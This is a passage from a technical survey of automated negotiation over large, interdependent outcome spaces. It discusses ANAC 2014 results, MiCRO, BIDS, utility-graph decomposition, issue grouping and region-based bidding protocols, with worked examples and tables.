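| Group2Agent | Greedy coordinate descent | 0.708 | 1.562 | 6 |
| E2Agent | Simulated annealing | 0.704 | 1.609 | 3 |
| kGAgent | Genetic algorithm | 0.677 | 1.463 | 10 |

AgentM won both categories. DoNA came second by own utility, only 0.002 ahead of Gangster, which is too little to show that DoNA was the better agent.

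Gangster and kGAgent, which used genetic algorithms, finished third and seventh. Agents that used simulated annealing finished first, fourth and sixth. The ranking does not show which search method is best, because the agents also differed in how they conceded, when they accepted offers and how they interpreted the opponent's offers.

The two utility columns also seem to use different measures. When every agent meets every other, the average combined utility should be twice the average own utility, but for the ten finalists the combined average is 1.56 and the own average is 0.70. The organisers probably applied the time discount to the agents' own scores but not to the combined ones. Subtracting one column from the other therefore does not give the opponents' utility.

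### The follow-up on 108 scenarios

After the competition, Aydoğan and colleagues tested AgentM, DoNA, Gangster, WhaleAgent and E2Agent on 108 generated scenarios. The scenarios had 2, 10 or 50 issues and 1, 10, 50 or 100 constraints per utility function. Constraints could also be bell- or cone-shaped, so that utility fell gradually from a peak instead of dropping to zero at the edge of a box.

The number of issues per constraint followed one of three patterns. In the "uniform" pattern, every constraint restricted the same number of issues. In the "power-law" pattern, a few constraints restricted most of the issues, and the rest restricted only a few issues each. In the third pattern, the number was random. Each agent could have any of the three patterns, which gives nine pairings and 3 × 4 × 9 = 108 scenarios.

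The researchers report 21,600 negotiations. Five agents form 20 pairings if the two roles count separately, and repeating each pairing five times in 108 scenarios gives 10,800 negotiations. The researchers therefore probably counted each negotiation twice, once for each of the two agents.

In these results, the combined utility does average twice the agents' own utility, so subtraction gives a fair estimate of what the opponents received.

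| Agent | Own utility | Opponents' utility | Distance to the frontier | Distance to the Nash point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangster | 0.543 | 0.514 | 0.117 | 0.180 |
| AgentM | 0.511 | 0.545 | 0.112 | 0.163 |
| WhaleAgent | 0.490 | 0.556 | 0.117 | 0.182 |
| E2Agent | 0.478 | 0.458 | 0.180 | 0.252 |
| DoNA | 0.353 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.434 |

Gangster, AgentM and WhaleAgent reached almost equally efficient deals and differed mainly in how they split the gains with their opponents. Gangster was the only one of the three that gained more than its opponents, while WhaleAgent gave away the most. A user who wants the highest utility would choose Gangster, although its lead may not come from a better search.

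The order changes in the largest spaces.

| Agent | Own utility, 2 issues | 10 issues | 50 issues | Distance to the frontier, 50 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangster | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.475 | 0.177 |
| AgentM | 0.557 | 0.512 | 0.463 | 0.158 |
| WhaleAgent | 0.492 | 0.509 | 0.469 | 0.145 |
| E2Agent | 0.492 | 0.503 | 0.439 | 0.198 |
| DoNA | 0.366 | 0.431 | 0.261 | 0.445 |

As the number of issues rose from 10 to 50, Gangster's own utility fell by 18 per cent and WhaleAgent's by 8 per cent. With 50 issues, WhaleAgent also came closest to the frontier and the Nash point and had the highest combined utility, possibly because its hill climb used every evaluation to improve one offer, while Gangster's genetic algorithm spread them over a population. An agent can sample only a tiny part of the space in three minutes, so finding a reasonably good offer quickly may be worth more than searching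 broadly. The experiment did not test this explanation, since the two agents also bargained differently.

Gangster achieved the highest utility for itself regardless of the number of constraints. The pattern of the constraints mattered more than their number. On all four measures, AgentM did best in the uniform scenarios, which Aydoğan and colleagues consider the most complex, and Gangster did best in the random ones.

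All the agents except DoNA had their lowest own utility in the random scenarios, yet all five also came closest to the frontier there. AgentM, for example, averaged a utility of 0.403 and a distance of 0.082 from the frontier in the random scenarios, compared with 0.570 and 0.137 in the uniform ones. Utilities were therefore probably low in the random scenarios because fewer deals were good for both sides, not because the agents searched badly. For the same reason, the fall in utility between 10 and 50 issues may not be due to search alone.

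### Measuring distance to a frontier nobody can enumerate

With two issues, Aydoğan and colleagues could find the exact Pareto frontier by checking all 100 offers. They must have estimated it for 10 or 50 issues, but they do not explain how. Unlike the agents, they knew both utility functions and all the constraints.

There are several ways to make such an estimate. A researcher could evaluate a large random sample and keep every offer that no other offer in the sample beats for both sides, although random offers often miss small boxes. It is usually more effective to search for good offers directly, for example by maximising

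λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂

for different values of λ between 0 and 1. Each exact maximum with λ strictly between 0 and 1 lies on the frontier, but this method misses frontier points that lie in a dent between two others. A multi-objective genetic algorithm can find those too. The finalist kGAgent used one called SPEA2 with an estimate of its opponent's preferences, and a researcher could run the same algorithm with the real utility functions.

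An incomplete search can make the measured distance too small or too large. Suppose two agents agree on a deal worth 0.65 to each.

| Points on the true frontier | Points the search found | True distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.80) | (0.68, 0.68) | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| (0.90, 0.50), (0.70, 0.70), (0.50, 0.90) | (0.90, 0.50), (0.50, 0.90) | 0.07 | 0.29 |

In the first case, the search found only a mediocre deal, so the agents seem to have done almost as well as possible. In the second, the search missed the frontier point nearest to their deal. Adding all the agents' deals to the estimate would help, because an agent occasionally finds a deal that the researcher's search missed.

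This uncertainty affects comparisons between outcome spaces of different sizes. AgentM's average distance was 0.091 with two issues, where an exact frontier was available, and 0.087 with ten. Either AgentM lost almost nothing by having to search a space of 10^10 offers, or the estimated frontier was too low. Comparisons between agents at the same size are safer if the distances for all five use the same estimated frontier.

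### Why DoNA came second and then last

Aydoğan and colleagues attribute DoNA's fall partly to stronger opponents and different scenarios. They add that DoNA looked for satisfactory deals instead of the best ones, which worked less well as utility functions became more complex.

The two parameters DoNA relied on suggest a more specific explanation. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) defines an agent's reservation value as the utility it receives if there is no agreement. In six of the twelve 2014 scenarios, this value was 0.75. An agent that walked out immediately in all six would have averaged 0.75 in them, more than any finalist except AgentM averaged overall. Where there was also a discount factor, leaving early avoided the loss of utility from a long negotiation. An agent that recognised these situations could therefore score well without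 finding good deals. Frequent walkouts would also explain why DoNA came second by its own utility but only eighth by combined utility.

The follow-up scenarios varied only the issues and the constraints. If they had no discount factor or reservation utility, DoNA's grid selected the same strategy every time, and DoNA got no utility from leaving a negotiation.

The way DoNA set its minimum may have made matters worse. It estimated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the utilities in a random sample, and used

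minimum = 1.2μ + 2.4σ.

For the furniture buyer's thousand offers, μ is 0.40 and σ is 0.24, so the minimum would be 1.05, which no offer can reach. If a function has a single small box and every sampled offer lies outside it, μ, σ and the minimum are all zero. DoNA may have had safeguards for such cases, but its own utility in the follow-up was only 0.19 with one constraint, compared with about 0.4 with ten or more. The formula measures how good random offers are, which can be very different from how good an offer a proper search could find.

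### MiCRO and the need for a complete list

Eight years after the competition, Gangster's developer introduced a far simpler strategy that does not model the opponent and has no settings to tune. MiCRO stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues describe its rules:

1. Before the negotiation, the agent lists all possible offers from best to worst for itself.
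2. If it has made no more different offers than its opponent, it proposes the next one on the list. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers, chosen at random.
3. It accepts any offer at least as good for it as the lowest offer it is currently willing to make.
4. It never proposes or accepts anything below its reservation utility.

An opponent that repeats its favourite offer gets no further concessions, so MiCRO avoids the weakness of a schedule that depends only on time.

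The furniture case shows how MiCRO works when a complete list of offers is available. Suppose both agents use MiCRO and order equally good offers at random.

| Turn | Utility the buyer asks for | Utility the seller asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 90 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 112 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The buyer proposes (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) between its 35th and 90th offers, but the seller rejects both because it still demands more. The seller proposes the same two between its 97th and 142nd offers, and the buyer accepts whichever comes first. The agents therefore always agree on a Nash point, after about 112 turns each on average. They never estimate each other's preferences or measure a distance.

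By 2022, ANAC had returned to two-agent negotiations, mostly with additive utility functions. MiCRO came ninth of 19 that year and second of 15 in 2023. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that a later analysis nevertheless found MiCRO to be the best 2022 entrant in game-theoretic terms, because it formed the best equilibrium among the submitted agents. De Jonge (2022) explains in *MiCRO Agent 2022* that the strategy is hard to exploit but cannot exploit weaker opponents, which may be why it placed lower in a mixed field.

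Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations among three agents and tested it against the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions on ten scenarios from 2015. MiCRO had the highest average utility, 0.814, and the 2018 winner, AgreeableAgent2018, came second with 0.805. The gap is about twice its standard error, so the evidence for a difference is borderline. When all three agents used MiCRO, each averaged 0.837, and none could gain by switching to a competition winner's strategy. But against one MiCRO agent and one agent using PonPoko, the 2017 winner, MiCRO was the worst of the four strategies, with an average utility of 0.631.

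These results come from outcome spaces small enough to list in full. Listing every outcome is impractical with ten issues and impossible with 50. An agent with an additive utility function could find its next-best offer without the full list, but an agent with a hidden function and interdependent issues could not.

Even if an agent could list every outcome, it would not have time to offer enough of them. In the furniture negotiation, each agent offers about 11 per cent of the possible outcomes before they agree. If a negotiation over ten issues required the same share, each agent would have to make 1.1 billion offers. At a thousand offers a second, that would take 13 days, and the 2014 competition allowed three minutes.

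Ties in utility can also stall a negotiation. If only 20 of the 50 issues affect the value of an agent's best offer, the agent has at least 10^30 offers that are equally good. Two MiCRO agents in this position could exchange new offers until the deadline without either giving up any utility.

An agent could run MiCRO on a sample instead, but its concessions would no longer be the smallest possible. With the 16 offers that self-sampling stored for the furniture buyer, the utility the buyer asks for would fall from 1.00 to 0.63 in 16 turns, while a seller with a complete list would still be asking for 0.92. MiCRO treats one new offer from each side as an even exchange, which is fair only if the two lists are about equally dense.

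### Tests in 2025 and 2026

MiCRO's success led its developer to argue that the usual ANAC scenarios may be too easy to show whether sophisticated strategies are any better. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues make the same argument about three-agent scenarios and call for richer, less predictable tests. Large spaces with interdependent issues would at least pose a different difficulty, because the agents in the 2014 competition had to search for offers that MiCRO takes from a list.

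Most research on negotiation between language models has addressed other questions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large-scale competition whose materials include instructions for agents in ordinary language. Under one set of instructions, the agent is to offer the other side unrelated favours and ask for ideas that would let both gain more. The alternating-offers protocol gives agents no way to ask for such ideas.

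In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two language models on bargaining, auctions and the division of goods, with 30 trials per condition in the first two tasks. The models reached a deal in about 97 and 93 per cent of the bargaining trials in free conversation, and in every trial with a structured protocol. In the auction, both models always produced an efficient allocation, but one bid its exact valuation every time and the other did so in only 3 per cent of trials. The three-party division task succeeded in just 4 per cent of trials, and the researchers treat it as a failed experiment.

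The language-model tests used tasks whose best outcome follows from a formula, so that the models' shortfall could be measured exactly. Such tasks lack the main difficulty of the 2014 scenarios, where neither the agents nor the organisers could find the best outcome by calculation or enumeration. The high success rates are therefore not evidence of how well a language model would handle 50 interdependent issues.

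A language model could help with part of that problem by asking the opponent which issues matter most and which depend on each other, although a self-interested opponent might not answer truthfully. The model would still need to evaluate its own offers. If its owner's preferences were available only through a function that scores one offer at a time, the model would do better to leave the search to a conventional algorithm, such as simulated annealing, and use the opponent's answers to decide where to search.

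## Searching when the structure of the utility function is known

The agents in the 2014 competition could only evaluate offers, but a visitor's agent at the trade fair has the list of its own constraints. It can use the list to rule out whole groups of offers without evaluating each one.

### Additive functions

An agent with an additive utility function can easily find its best offer by choosing the best value for each issue separately. As it concedes, it needs offers whose utility matches a lower target. These are harder to find because many combinations of scores could add up to the target. This is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is hard in general.

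Koça, Jonker and Baarslag (2022), in *Enabling Negotiating Agents to Explore Very Large Outcome Spaces*, solve this problem approximately with an algorithm called BIDS (Bidding using Diversified Search). In their example, a buyer and a supplier have to agree on delivery dates for 100 shipments. With 365 possible dates per shipment, there are about 10^256 schedules.

BIDS uses dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem, stores the answers and uses them to solve larger versions. Suppose the furniture seller, whose function is additive, wants an offer worth 160 of its 195 points. If it chooses table 1, worth 90 points, it needs 70 more from the price and the chair. Chair 1 is worth 25 and price level 4 is worth the remaining 45, so the offer is (4, 1, 1). With table 0, worth 60 points, the price and chair would have to add up to 100, but the closest totals are 95 and 105.

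The agent avoids repeating such calculations by storing the best way to reach each total, first with the price alone, then with the price and chair, and finally with all three issues. At each stage, it tries every value of the new issue and looks up the best way to reach the rest of the total with the earlier issues.

The seller's scores are all multiples of five, so it needs only 40 different totals. If scores can have any number of decimals, the same remainder rarely comes up twice, so storing answers helps little. Even three shipments could then require about 49 million (365³) calculations. BIDS therefore rounds each remainder to p decimal places. With N issues of V values each, the table has about N × 10^p entries and takes about N × V × 10^p steps to fill. Rounding adds an error of at most 10^-p per issue, or N × 10^-p in total. The following figures are for 100 issues with ten values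 each.

| Decimal places (p) | Table entries | Steps to fill the table | Largest error in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 1 million | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 million | 10 million | 0.01 |
| 5 | 10 million | 100 million | 0.001 |

The agent fills the table before the negotiation and can then find an offer for any target almost at once. The published pseudocode for BIDS mistakenly selects the value that gives the lowest utility instead of the one that comes closest to the target.

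Koça and colleagues also surveyed the agents entered in ANAC between 2010 and 2021 and found that 87 per cent relied on one of three kinds of search.

| Search | Share of agents | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Utility lookup | 20% | The offer closest to a target utility |
| Utility sampling | 50% | Offers within a range of utilities |
| Trade-off | 17% | The best offer by some other measure, such as closeness to the opponent's offers, above a minimum utility |

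BIDS handles a utility lookup directly. For utility sampling, it draws several target utilities from the range and looks up an offer for each. For a trade-off, it samples offers above the minimum utility in the same way and picks the best one, with no guarantee of how good it is.

A similar table could do better for the closest-offer rule. Squared Euclidean distance is also a sum over issues, so the agent could store the smallest distance to the opponent's offer for each utility total. With ten issues of ten values each and utilities rounded to three decimal places, filling this table would take about 100,000 steps for each offer received. *Search algorithms for automated negotiation in large domains* (Koça, de Jonge and Baarslag) presents further algorithms for finding offers above a utility threshold and offers that suit both sides.

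In the 2022 tests, an agent using BIDS on a laptop could negotiate over up to 250 issues with ten values each, or 10^250 outcomes, in a two-minute session. The best entrant from the 2021 competition managed 25 issues. This comparison overstates BIDS's advantage, because the 2014 finalists had already negotiated over 50 issues with a harder kind of function. Simulated annealing and a genetic algorithm could handle more issues than BIDS, which ran out of time while filling its table. BIDS came closer to the target utilities than they did, but its successive offers varied less.

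"Could negotiate" here means only that the agent exchanged at least one offer. The agent rejected every offer it received, so the tests measure how well BIDS searches but not what deals it leads to.

### Why interdependence breaks the table

BIDS keeps one partial offer for each utility total and discards the rest. This is safe with an additive utility function because each value of the next issue adds the same utility whatever the earlier values were.

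For the furniture buyer, price level 1 is worth 100 points, and no chair earns anything until the buyer also chooses a table. Each of the ten chairs therefore gives a total of 100 with price level 1, and BIDS would keep only one of them. If it kept chair 5, the best table would raise the total to 130, and the search would never find the offers worth 160.

The buyer could fix this by keeping a separate entry for each chair. In general, the agent needs an entry for every combination of earlier values that still affects later issues. This is practical if the function has few links between issues. If every issue affects every other, the table grows as large as the outcome space.

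Branch and bound can also rule out offers when issues are interdependent. The agent fixes the values of a few issues and calculates an upper limit on the utility of any offer that contains them. If the limit is below the agent's target, the agent discards all those offers without evaluating each one.

Suppose the furniture buyer wants to find every offer worth at least 150 points. With price level 2 and chair 1, the price earns 50 points and the three boxes that include chair 1 can add at most 90. No table can bring the total to 150, so one calculation lets the buyer discard all ten offers with that price and chair. The same test rules out 82 of the 100 combinations of price and chair, leaving 180 offers to evaluate, including all 34 that the buyer wants.

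In *Negotiation Algorithms for Large Agreement Spaces*, De Jonge used branch and bound to find deals to propose under non-linear utility functions, and tested it on the board game Diplomacy and the Negotiating Salesmen Problem. Branch and bound discards a group of deals when the upper bound on their utility is too low, so an agent can discard more when its bounds are tight. If many constraints could each still be satisfied, but rarely all at once, the calculated bounds may be too high to rule out many deals.

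### Learning the buyer's utility graph

Robu and colleagues let a seller use a utility graph, which shows the links between issues, to estimate a buyer's preferences without a mediator. The two agents bargain over which of 50 items to include and at what price. The buyer's value depends on combinations of items, while the seller's cost is the sum of the individual item costs. Because the price can divide any gain between the agents, the efficient bundles are those with the largest difference between the buyer's value and the seller's cost.

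The seller starts with a graph of every link that any buyer might have. A seller of journal articles, for example, could link articles in the same category or by the same author. For each cluster of linked items, it keeps a table of what it thinks each combination is worth to the buyer. After each counter-offer, it takes these steps:

1. It finds the clusters where the buyer asked for a different combination from the one the seller last proposed.
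2. In each of these clusters, it multiplies the estimated value of the buyer's combination by 1 + α and all other values by 1 − α.
3. It searches for the bundle with the largest estimated gain and proposes it at a price that falls steadily over time.

The seller uses α = 0.1 for clusters that contribute more than an average share of the expected gain, and 0.4 for the others. It therefore concedes more slowly on clusters where it expects to gain more.

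Suppose the seller estimates that items 5 and 6 together are worth $10 to the buyer, and that items 3, 5 and 6 are worth $14. The buyer then asks for only 5 and 6. With α = 0.1, this request raises the first estimate to $11 and lowers the second to $12.60. If item 3 costs the seller $1, the seller still includes it. If the buyer repeats the request, the estimates become $12.10 and $11.34, and the seller drops item 3. With α = 0.4, the seller drops it after the first request.

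Multiplication works only if the estimates are positive, because a value of zero never changes and a negative value falls further when the buyer asks for that combination. The tables should therefore hold the total value of each combination, not just its joint effect, which is negative for items that can replace each other.

In 2,400 simulated negotiations, the agents achieved about 97 per cent of the maximum gain even when the items were strongly interdependent. They settled on a bundle within about 20 steps, although agreeing on the price could take longer. Robu and colleagues compare this with around 2,000 steps for Klein and colleagues' method, which needs no prior information.

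The seller had good prior information, with a starting graph that contained all the buyer's real links and initial estimates that were correct on average. The simulated buyer always proposed the bundle it liked best. A buyer that asked for unwanted items as a bargaining tactic would mislead the seller.

### Splitting the search into clusters

To find the best bundle in step 3, the seller divides the graph into parts. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* develops this method for much larger graphs.

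Take 21 yes/no issues that consist of two clusters of ten and one linking issue. The linking issue affects both clusters, but the clusters have no direct links to each other. There are 2^21 = 2,097,152 possible offers. Once the agent fixes the linking issue at "no", the best choice in one cluster no longer depends on the other. It can search the 2^10 = 1,024 combinations in each cluster separately and add the two best results. It then does the same with the linking issue at "yes" and keeps the better total. This takes

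2 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 4,096 evaluations.

With c linking issues and m clusters of sizes g₁ to g_m, the number of evaluations is

2^c × (2^g₁ + 2^g₂ + … + 2^g_m).

To do this, the agent only needs to know which issues are linked, not the whole formula of its utility function. While it searches one cluster, it can hold the other cluster's values fixed and evaluate complete offers, because the fixed part contributes the same amount to each offer's utility.

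The agent can choose where to divide the graph. If there are too few clusters, each is too large to search, but adding too many increases the number of linking issues. *Using utility graphs* uses existing graph-partitioning software to try different numbers of clusters. For 1,000 issues, the search needed the least computation with about 40 clusters of 25.

The pattern of links between issues greatly affects the results. In a random graph, the links are spread evenly across the issues. In a small-world graph, most links join neighbours. In a scale-free graph, a few issues have many links and most have only one or two. The table shows the average results for 50 yes/no issues with 50 links. It also gives the time taken on the trade-fair phone and at one second per evaluation.

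| Graph | Linking issues | Evaluations | Time on the phone | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 2–4 | 60,669 | 1.2 seconds | 17 hours |
| Small-world | 4–5 | 142,336 | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 days |
| Random | 8–10 | 806,912 | 16 seconds | 9.3 days |

Checking all 2^50 offers would take the phone more than 700 years. Scale-free graphs are the easiest to search because fixing the values of a few highly connected issues breaks most of the links. *Using utility graphs* predicts that such graphs will be common in electronic commerce because many web and social networks have this form, though those networks don't measure anyone's preferences.

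The work's own formula does not support its suggestion that the method could handle thousands or even tens of thousands of issues if the graph is scale-free. With 10,000 issues, about 2.5 per cent, or 250, were linking issues, which have 2^250 (about 10^75) combinations. The reported speed-ups for 500 to 2,000 issues were calculated relative to checking every offer, not measured in completed negotiations. A recursive search, which the work mentions as a possible improvement, could avoid some of this computation because a linking issue that connects only two clusters need not be combined with all the other linking issues.

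### Asking for values or comparisons

In *Using utility graphs*, a mediator searches for the offer with the highest total utility for the two agents. The mediator can ask each agent for its exact utility for an offer (a value query) or which of two offers it prefers (a comparison query). Comparison queries let the agents keep their utilities private.

Without numerical utilities to add up, the mediator looks for all the Pareto-efficient combinations in each cluster. It sorts each cluster's combinations by one agent's preferences and goes down the list, keeping a combination only if the other agent prefers it to all those kept so far.

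The same procedure works on complete offers. Four of the furniture offers, in order of the buyer's preference, are (1, 1, 6), (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (4, 1, 1). The mediator keeps the first two because the seller prefers the second to the first. It drops (1, 1, 7), which the seller likes less than (1, 2, 1), and keeps (4, 1, 1), the seller's favourite.

After finding the efficient combinations in each cluster, the mediator uses more comparisons to merge them. For scale-free graphs with up to 100 issues, the mediator had to ask about 4 to 5.5 times as many questions with comparison queries as with value queries. That is a reasonable trade for privacy if a program answers them, but even the 60,669 value queries for 50 issues would be far too many for a person.

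An agent can divide its own utility function into clusters in the same way without a mediator. The mediator combines both sides' preferences, but it still needs information on which issues are linked for each side. Two agents at the trade fair would have to share that information or guess it, as Robu and colleagues' seller does.

### Ten values per issue

With ten-valued issues, each 2 in the cost formula becomes 10:

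10^c × (10^g₁ + 10^g₂ + … + 10^g_m).

The furniture buyer can search the ten prices separately from the 100 combinations of chair and table, because price is not linked to either. This takes 110 evaluations instead of 1,000.

Larger clusters quickly become impractical. One linking issue and two clusters of ten issues each would require 2 × 10^11 evaluations, which would take the phone 46 days, compared with less than a tenth of a second for yes/no issues. In one minute, the phone can make three million evaluations. With two equal clusters, that limits the number of linking issues plus the size of one cluster to at most six, or 20 for yes/no issues.

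The next table applies the formula to 50 ten-valued issues.

| Linking issues | Clusters | Evaluations | Time on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 clusters of 4 | 1.2 × 10^7 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 6 clusters of 8 | 6 × 10^10 | 14 days |
| 5 | 15 clusters of 3 | 1.5 × 10^9 | 8 hours |
| 8 | 14 clusters of 3 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 11 months |

An agent could find its best offer among 10^50 in four minutes, but only if fixing the values of two issues leaves clusters of at most four issues. The graph must therefore be much sparser for issues with ten values than for yes/no issues.

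Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues used random functions in which every issue is linked to every other. An agent cannot divide these issues into clusters, so it would have to use bounds or sampling.

### Grouping issues and ignoring weak links

If a utility function has too many links between issues to divide cleanly, the agents can still divide it by ignoring the weakest links. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010) do this in *An Approach to Scalable Multi-issue Negotiation*, using weighted constraints and issues with ten possible values each. Each agent tells a mediator how strongly each pair of issues is linked. The mediator adds up these strengths and uses simulated annealing to sort the issues into a set number of groups, keeping as much of the total link strength as possible inside the groups. It then looks for a partial agreement in each group.

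The researchers tested four measures of link strength: the number of constraints that restrict both issues, the total order of those constraints, their total points, and the product of total order and total points. In one of the test settings, using the product led to significantly better deals than using the number of constraints.

The furniture buyer loses nothing by separating price from the furniture, but separating the chair from the table could produce (1, 1, 3), which combines values from good offers but is worse than those offers. Counting values one issue at a time can produce the same result.

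In the experiments, using more groups reduced the number of failed negotiations, but the deals were poorer because more links crossed group boundaries. The original protocol, which doesn't use groups, produced better deals when it succeeded, but it failed every time once the problems were large enough.

In *Scalable Negotiation Protocol based on Issue-Grouping for Highly Nonlinear Situation*, Fujita, Ito and Klein let each agent propose its own groups of issues, and the mediator merges groups that overlap. The mediator then changes the contract step by step within each group, and the agents vote on each change. Each vote is accept (2), weakly accept (1), weakly reject (−1) or reject (−2).

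This protocol found better deals than annealing without groups. However, it ran 500 steps in every group, while the ungrouped method ran 500 in total, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra search.

Voting also gives agents a reason to exaggerate. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2011), in *Efficient Issue-Grouping Approach for Multi-Issues Negotiation between Exaggerator Agents*, report that an agent that always votes strongly gets a better outcome but lowers the total utility. They therefore limit the number of strong votes. Zhang, Klein and Marsa-Maestre (2014), in *Scalable Complex Contract Negotiation with Structured Search and Agenda Management*, arrange the search in a hierarchy instead, and report that this greatly improves scalability.

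### Approximating the function with an additive one

An agent can also remove the dependencies between issues from its own utility function and negotiate with the simplified version. *Eliminating issue dependencies in complex negotiation domains* lists this as an alternative to using a mediator or exponentially more powerful computers. Hindriks, Jonker and Tykhonov use a weighted approximation to replace the interdependent function with an additive one, which the agent can search efficiently, for example with BIDS.

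The simplest approximation gives every offer equal weight. The furniture buyer would score each chair by its average points over the ten tables, and each table by its average over the ten chairs. Chairs 0 to 3 have the highest chair average, at 26 points. Tables 2 and 3 have the highest table average, at 36, ahead of table 6 at 30. The approximation therefore ranks chair 1 with table 2 or 3 above chair 1 with table 6, even though the buyer values the former at 30 points and the latter at 60.

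Giving more weight to likely deals can help. If the buyer expects the seller to insist on table 1, it can score the chairs only by their value with that table. Chairs 0 to 6 earn 30 points and chairs 7 to 9 earn nothing, which is exactly right for any deal that includes table 1. If the seller doesn't insist on table 1, the scores will mislead the buyer.

The buyer can also use the approximation to choose which offers to evaluate with its real utility function. In the equal-weight version, the buyer's best offer, chair 1 with table 6, ranks below 14 of the 100 furniture pairs and ties with three others, so the buyer would find it by evaluating the top 18.

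## Exchanging regions or constraints instead of single offers

An agent that knows its own constraints can use them in its messages as well as in its search. The furniture buyer, for example, gets a utility of 0.81 from every offer with price level 0 or 1, a chair from 0 to 3 and a table from 0 to 3. The buyer can describe all 32 of these offers with three ranges, which take six numbers, as many as two single offers.

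Suppose the seller insists on at least 0.69, which only two of the 32 offers give it. If the buyer sends one of the 32 at random, it has a 6 per cent chance of picking one of those two, and with three offers it has an 18 per cent chance. If it sends the whole region, both are included. The seller still has to find them, so sending a region shifts part of the search from the sender to the recipient. This can help agents that have explored only part of their utility functions, because they need only find regions that overlap, rather than the same deal.

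### Region bids and a mediator

Ito and colleagues built a protocol on this idea for two or more agents with weighted constraints.

1. Each agent evaluates a set number of random offers.
2. From each of these offers, it runs a short simulated annealing search to reach a nearby peak.
3. If the peak's utility is above a threshold, the agent finds every constraint that the peak satisfies and takes the box where they all overlap. It sends this box to a mediator as a bid, together with its utility.
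4. The mediator looks for combinations of bids, one from each agent, that have at least one offer in common. It chooses the combination with the highest total utility.

If the furniture buyer draws (1, 8, 8), worth 120 points, annealing could take it to (1, 8, 3), worth 150. That offer satisfies the constraint on price levels 0 and 1 and the one on chairs 7 to 9 with tables 2 to 4, so the bid covers the 18 offers that satisfy both. The buyer may have evaluated only a few of them, but it knows that the others are also worth at least 150.

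Another short search might stop at (1, 2, 1) and produce a bid for the 32 offers worth 130 points. Suppose the seller bids for price levels 1 to 3, chairs 1 and 2, and table 1, which earn it 135 points. The two boxes share (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), the two Nash points.

With four agents and ten issues, the protocol achieved about 80 per cent of the best possible total utility, compared with about 40 per cent for hill climbing.

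The mediator's work grows quickly with the number of agents, because it may have to check every combination of bids. The researchers therefore capped combinations at 6.4 million, which allows two agents about 2,530 bids each, but four agents only about 50 each and five only about 23. *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations* (Fujita, Ito and Klein, 2008) reports that about 40 per cent of negotiations failed with five agents and seven issues.

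### Why more sampling can lead to fewer deals

In Ito and colleagues' experiments, agents were often less likely to reach agreement when they sampled more of their utility functions. With seven issues, the failure rate rose from 5 per cent at 100 samples per issue to 20 per cent at 900.

High peaks tend to be narrow because the region where several boxes overlap is usually smaller than any one of them. An agent that samples more finds higher peaks, so its bids cover smaller regions. If it can send only a limited number of bids, the narrow bids may displace wider ones with lower utility.

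The effect of width is simple to calculate for two boxes, one from each agent, that restrict all seven issues to ranges of the same width, placed at random among ten values.

| Values in each range | Chance of overlap on one issue | Chance of overlap on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 67% |
| 4 | 76% | 14% |
| 3 | 53% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.03% |

Removing one value from each range makes little difference on a single issue, but the effect multiplies across seven issues. Agents with many bids have many pairs that could overlap, but they would need thousands of pairs to make up for ranges of only two values.

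Marsa-Maestre, Lopez-Carmona and colleagues showed in 2009 that the performance of such bidding methods drops drastically when utility functions are highly nonlinear. In their alternative, an agent weighs a region's utility against the chance that it will lead to a deal, for which the region's size is a natural guide. A score of the form

Q = u^α × v^(1−α)

does this, where u is the region's utility, v is the number of offers in it, and α lies between 0 and 1. An agent with a high α cares mostly about utility. The table gives the scores for three of the furniture buyer's possible bids, all with price level 0 or 1.

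| Chairs and tables | Utility | Offers | Q, α = 0.95 | Q, α = 0.9 | Q, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs 0–3, table 6 | 1.00 | 8 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 2.83 |
| Chairs 7–9, tables 2–4 | 0.94 | 18 | 1.09 | 1.26 | 4.11 |
| Chairs 0–3, tables 0–3 | 0.81 | 32 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 5.10 |

The buyer would rank a different bid first at each α. Only the last bid overlaps with the seller's, so a buyer that looked mainly at utility would probably miss the deal.

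The new mechanisms failed less often and found better deals on highly nonlinear functions. According to Lopez-Carmona and colleagues, the mediator in the same line of work also gained a faster, probabilistic search and could send the agents feedback if their first bids produced no deal.

Marsa-Maestre and colleagues also describe an incentive to bid selfishly. If the other agents bid for wide regions, an agent can bid only for its narrow favourites and still have a fair chance of a deal, which will then be one it favours. If every agent does this, few bids overlap and everyone loses. Wider bids help the whole group, but an agent that widens its own bid risks a deal it likes less. Ito and colleagues' mediator also relies on the utilities that agents state for their bids, which an agent could overstate to influence the choice.

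### Shrinking regions without a mediator

The region-based protocol of Lopez-Carmona and colleagues needs neither a mediator nor a list of constraints. It borrows from pattern search, an optimisation method that tests points around its current position and adjusts the spacing between them according to the results. The agents first agree on a series of region sizes. Each region is a cube with the same edge length on every issue. In the main experiments, where every issue ran from 0 to 100, the largest cubes had edges of 50 and the smallest were so tiny that they amounted to single offers. The negotiation then proceeds as follows:

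1. Both agents propose a cube of the largest size at the same time. To find one, an agent uses simulated annealing to reach a local optimum of its own utility function and centres the cube there.
2. Each agent accepts the other's cube, rejects it or asks the other agent to move it in a certain direction.
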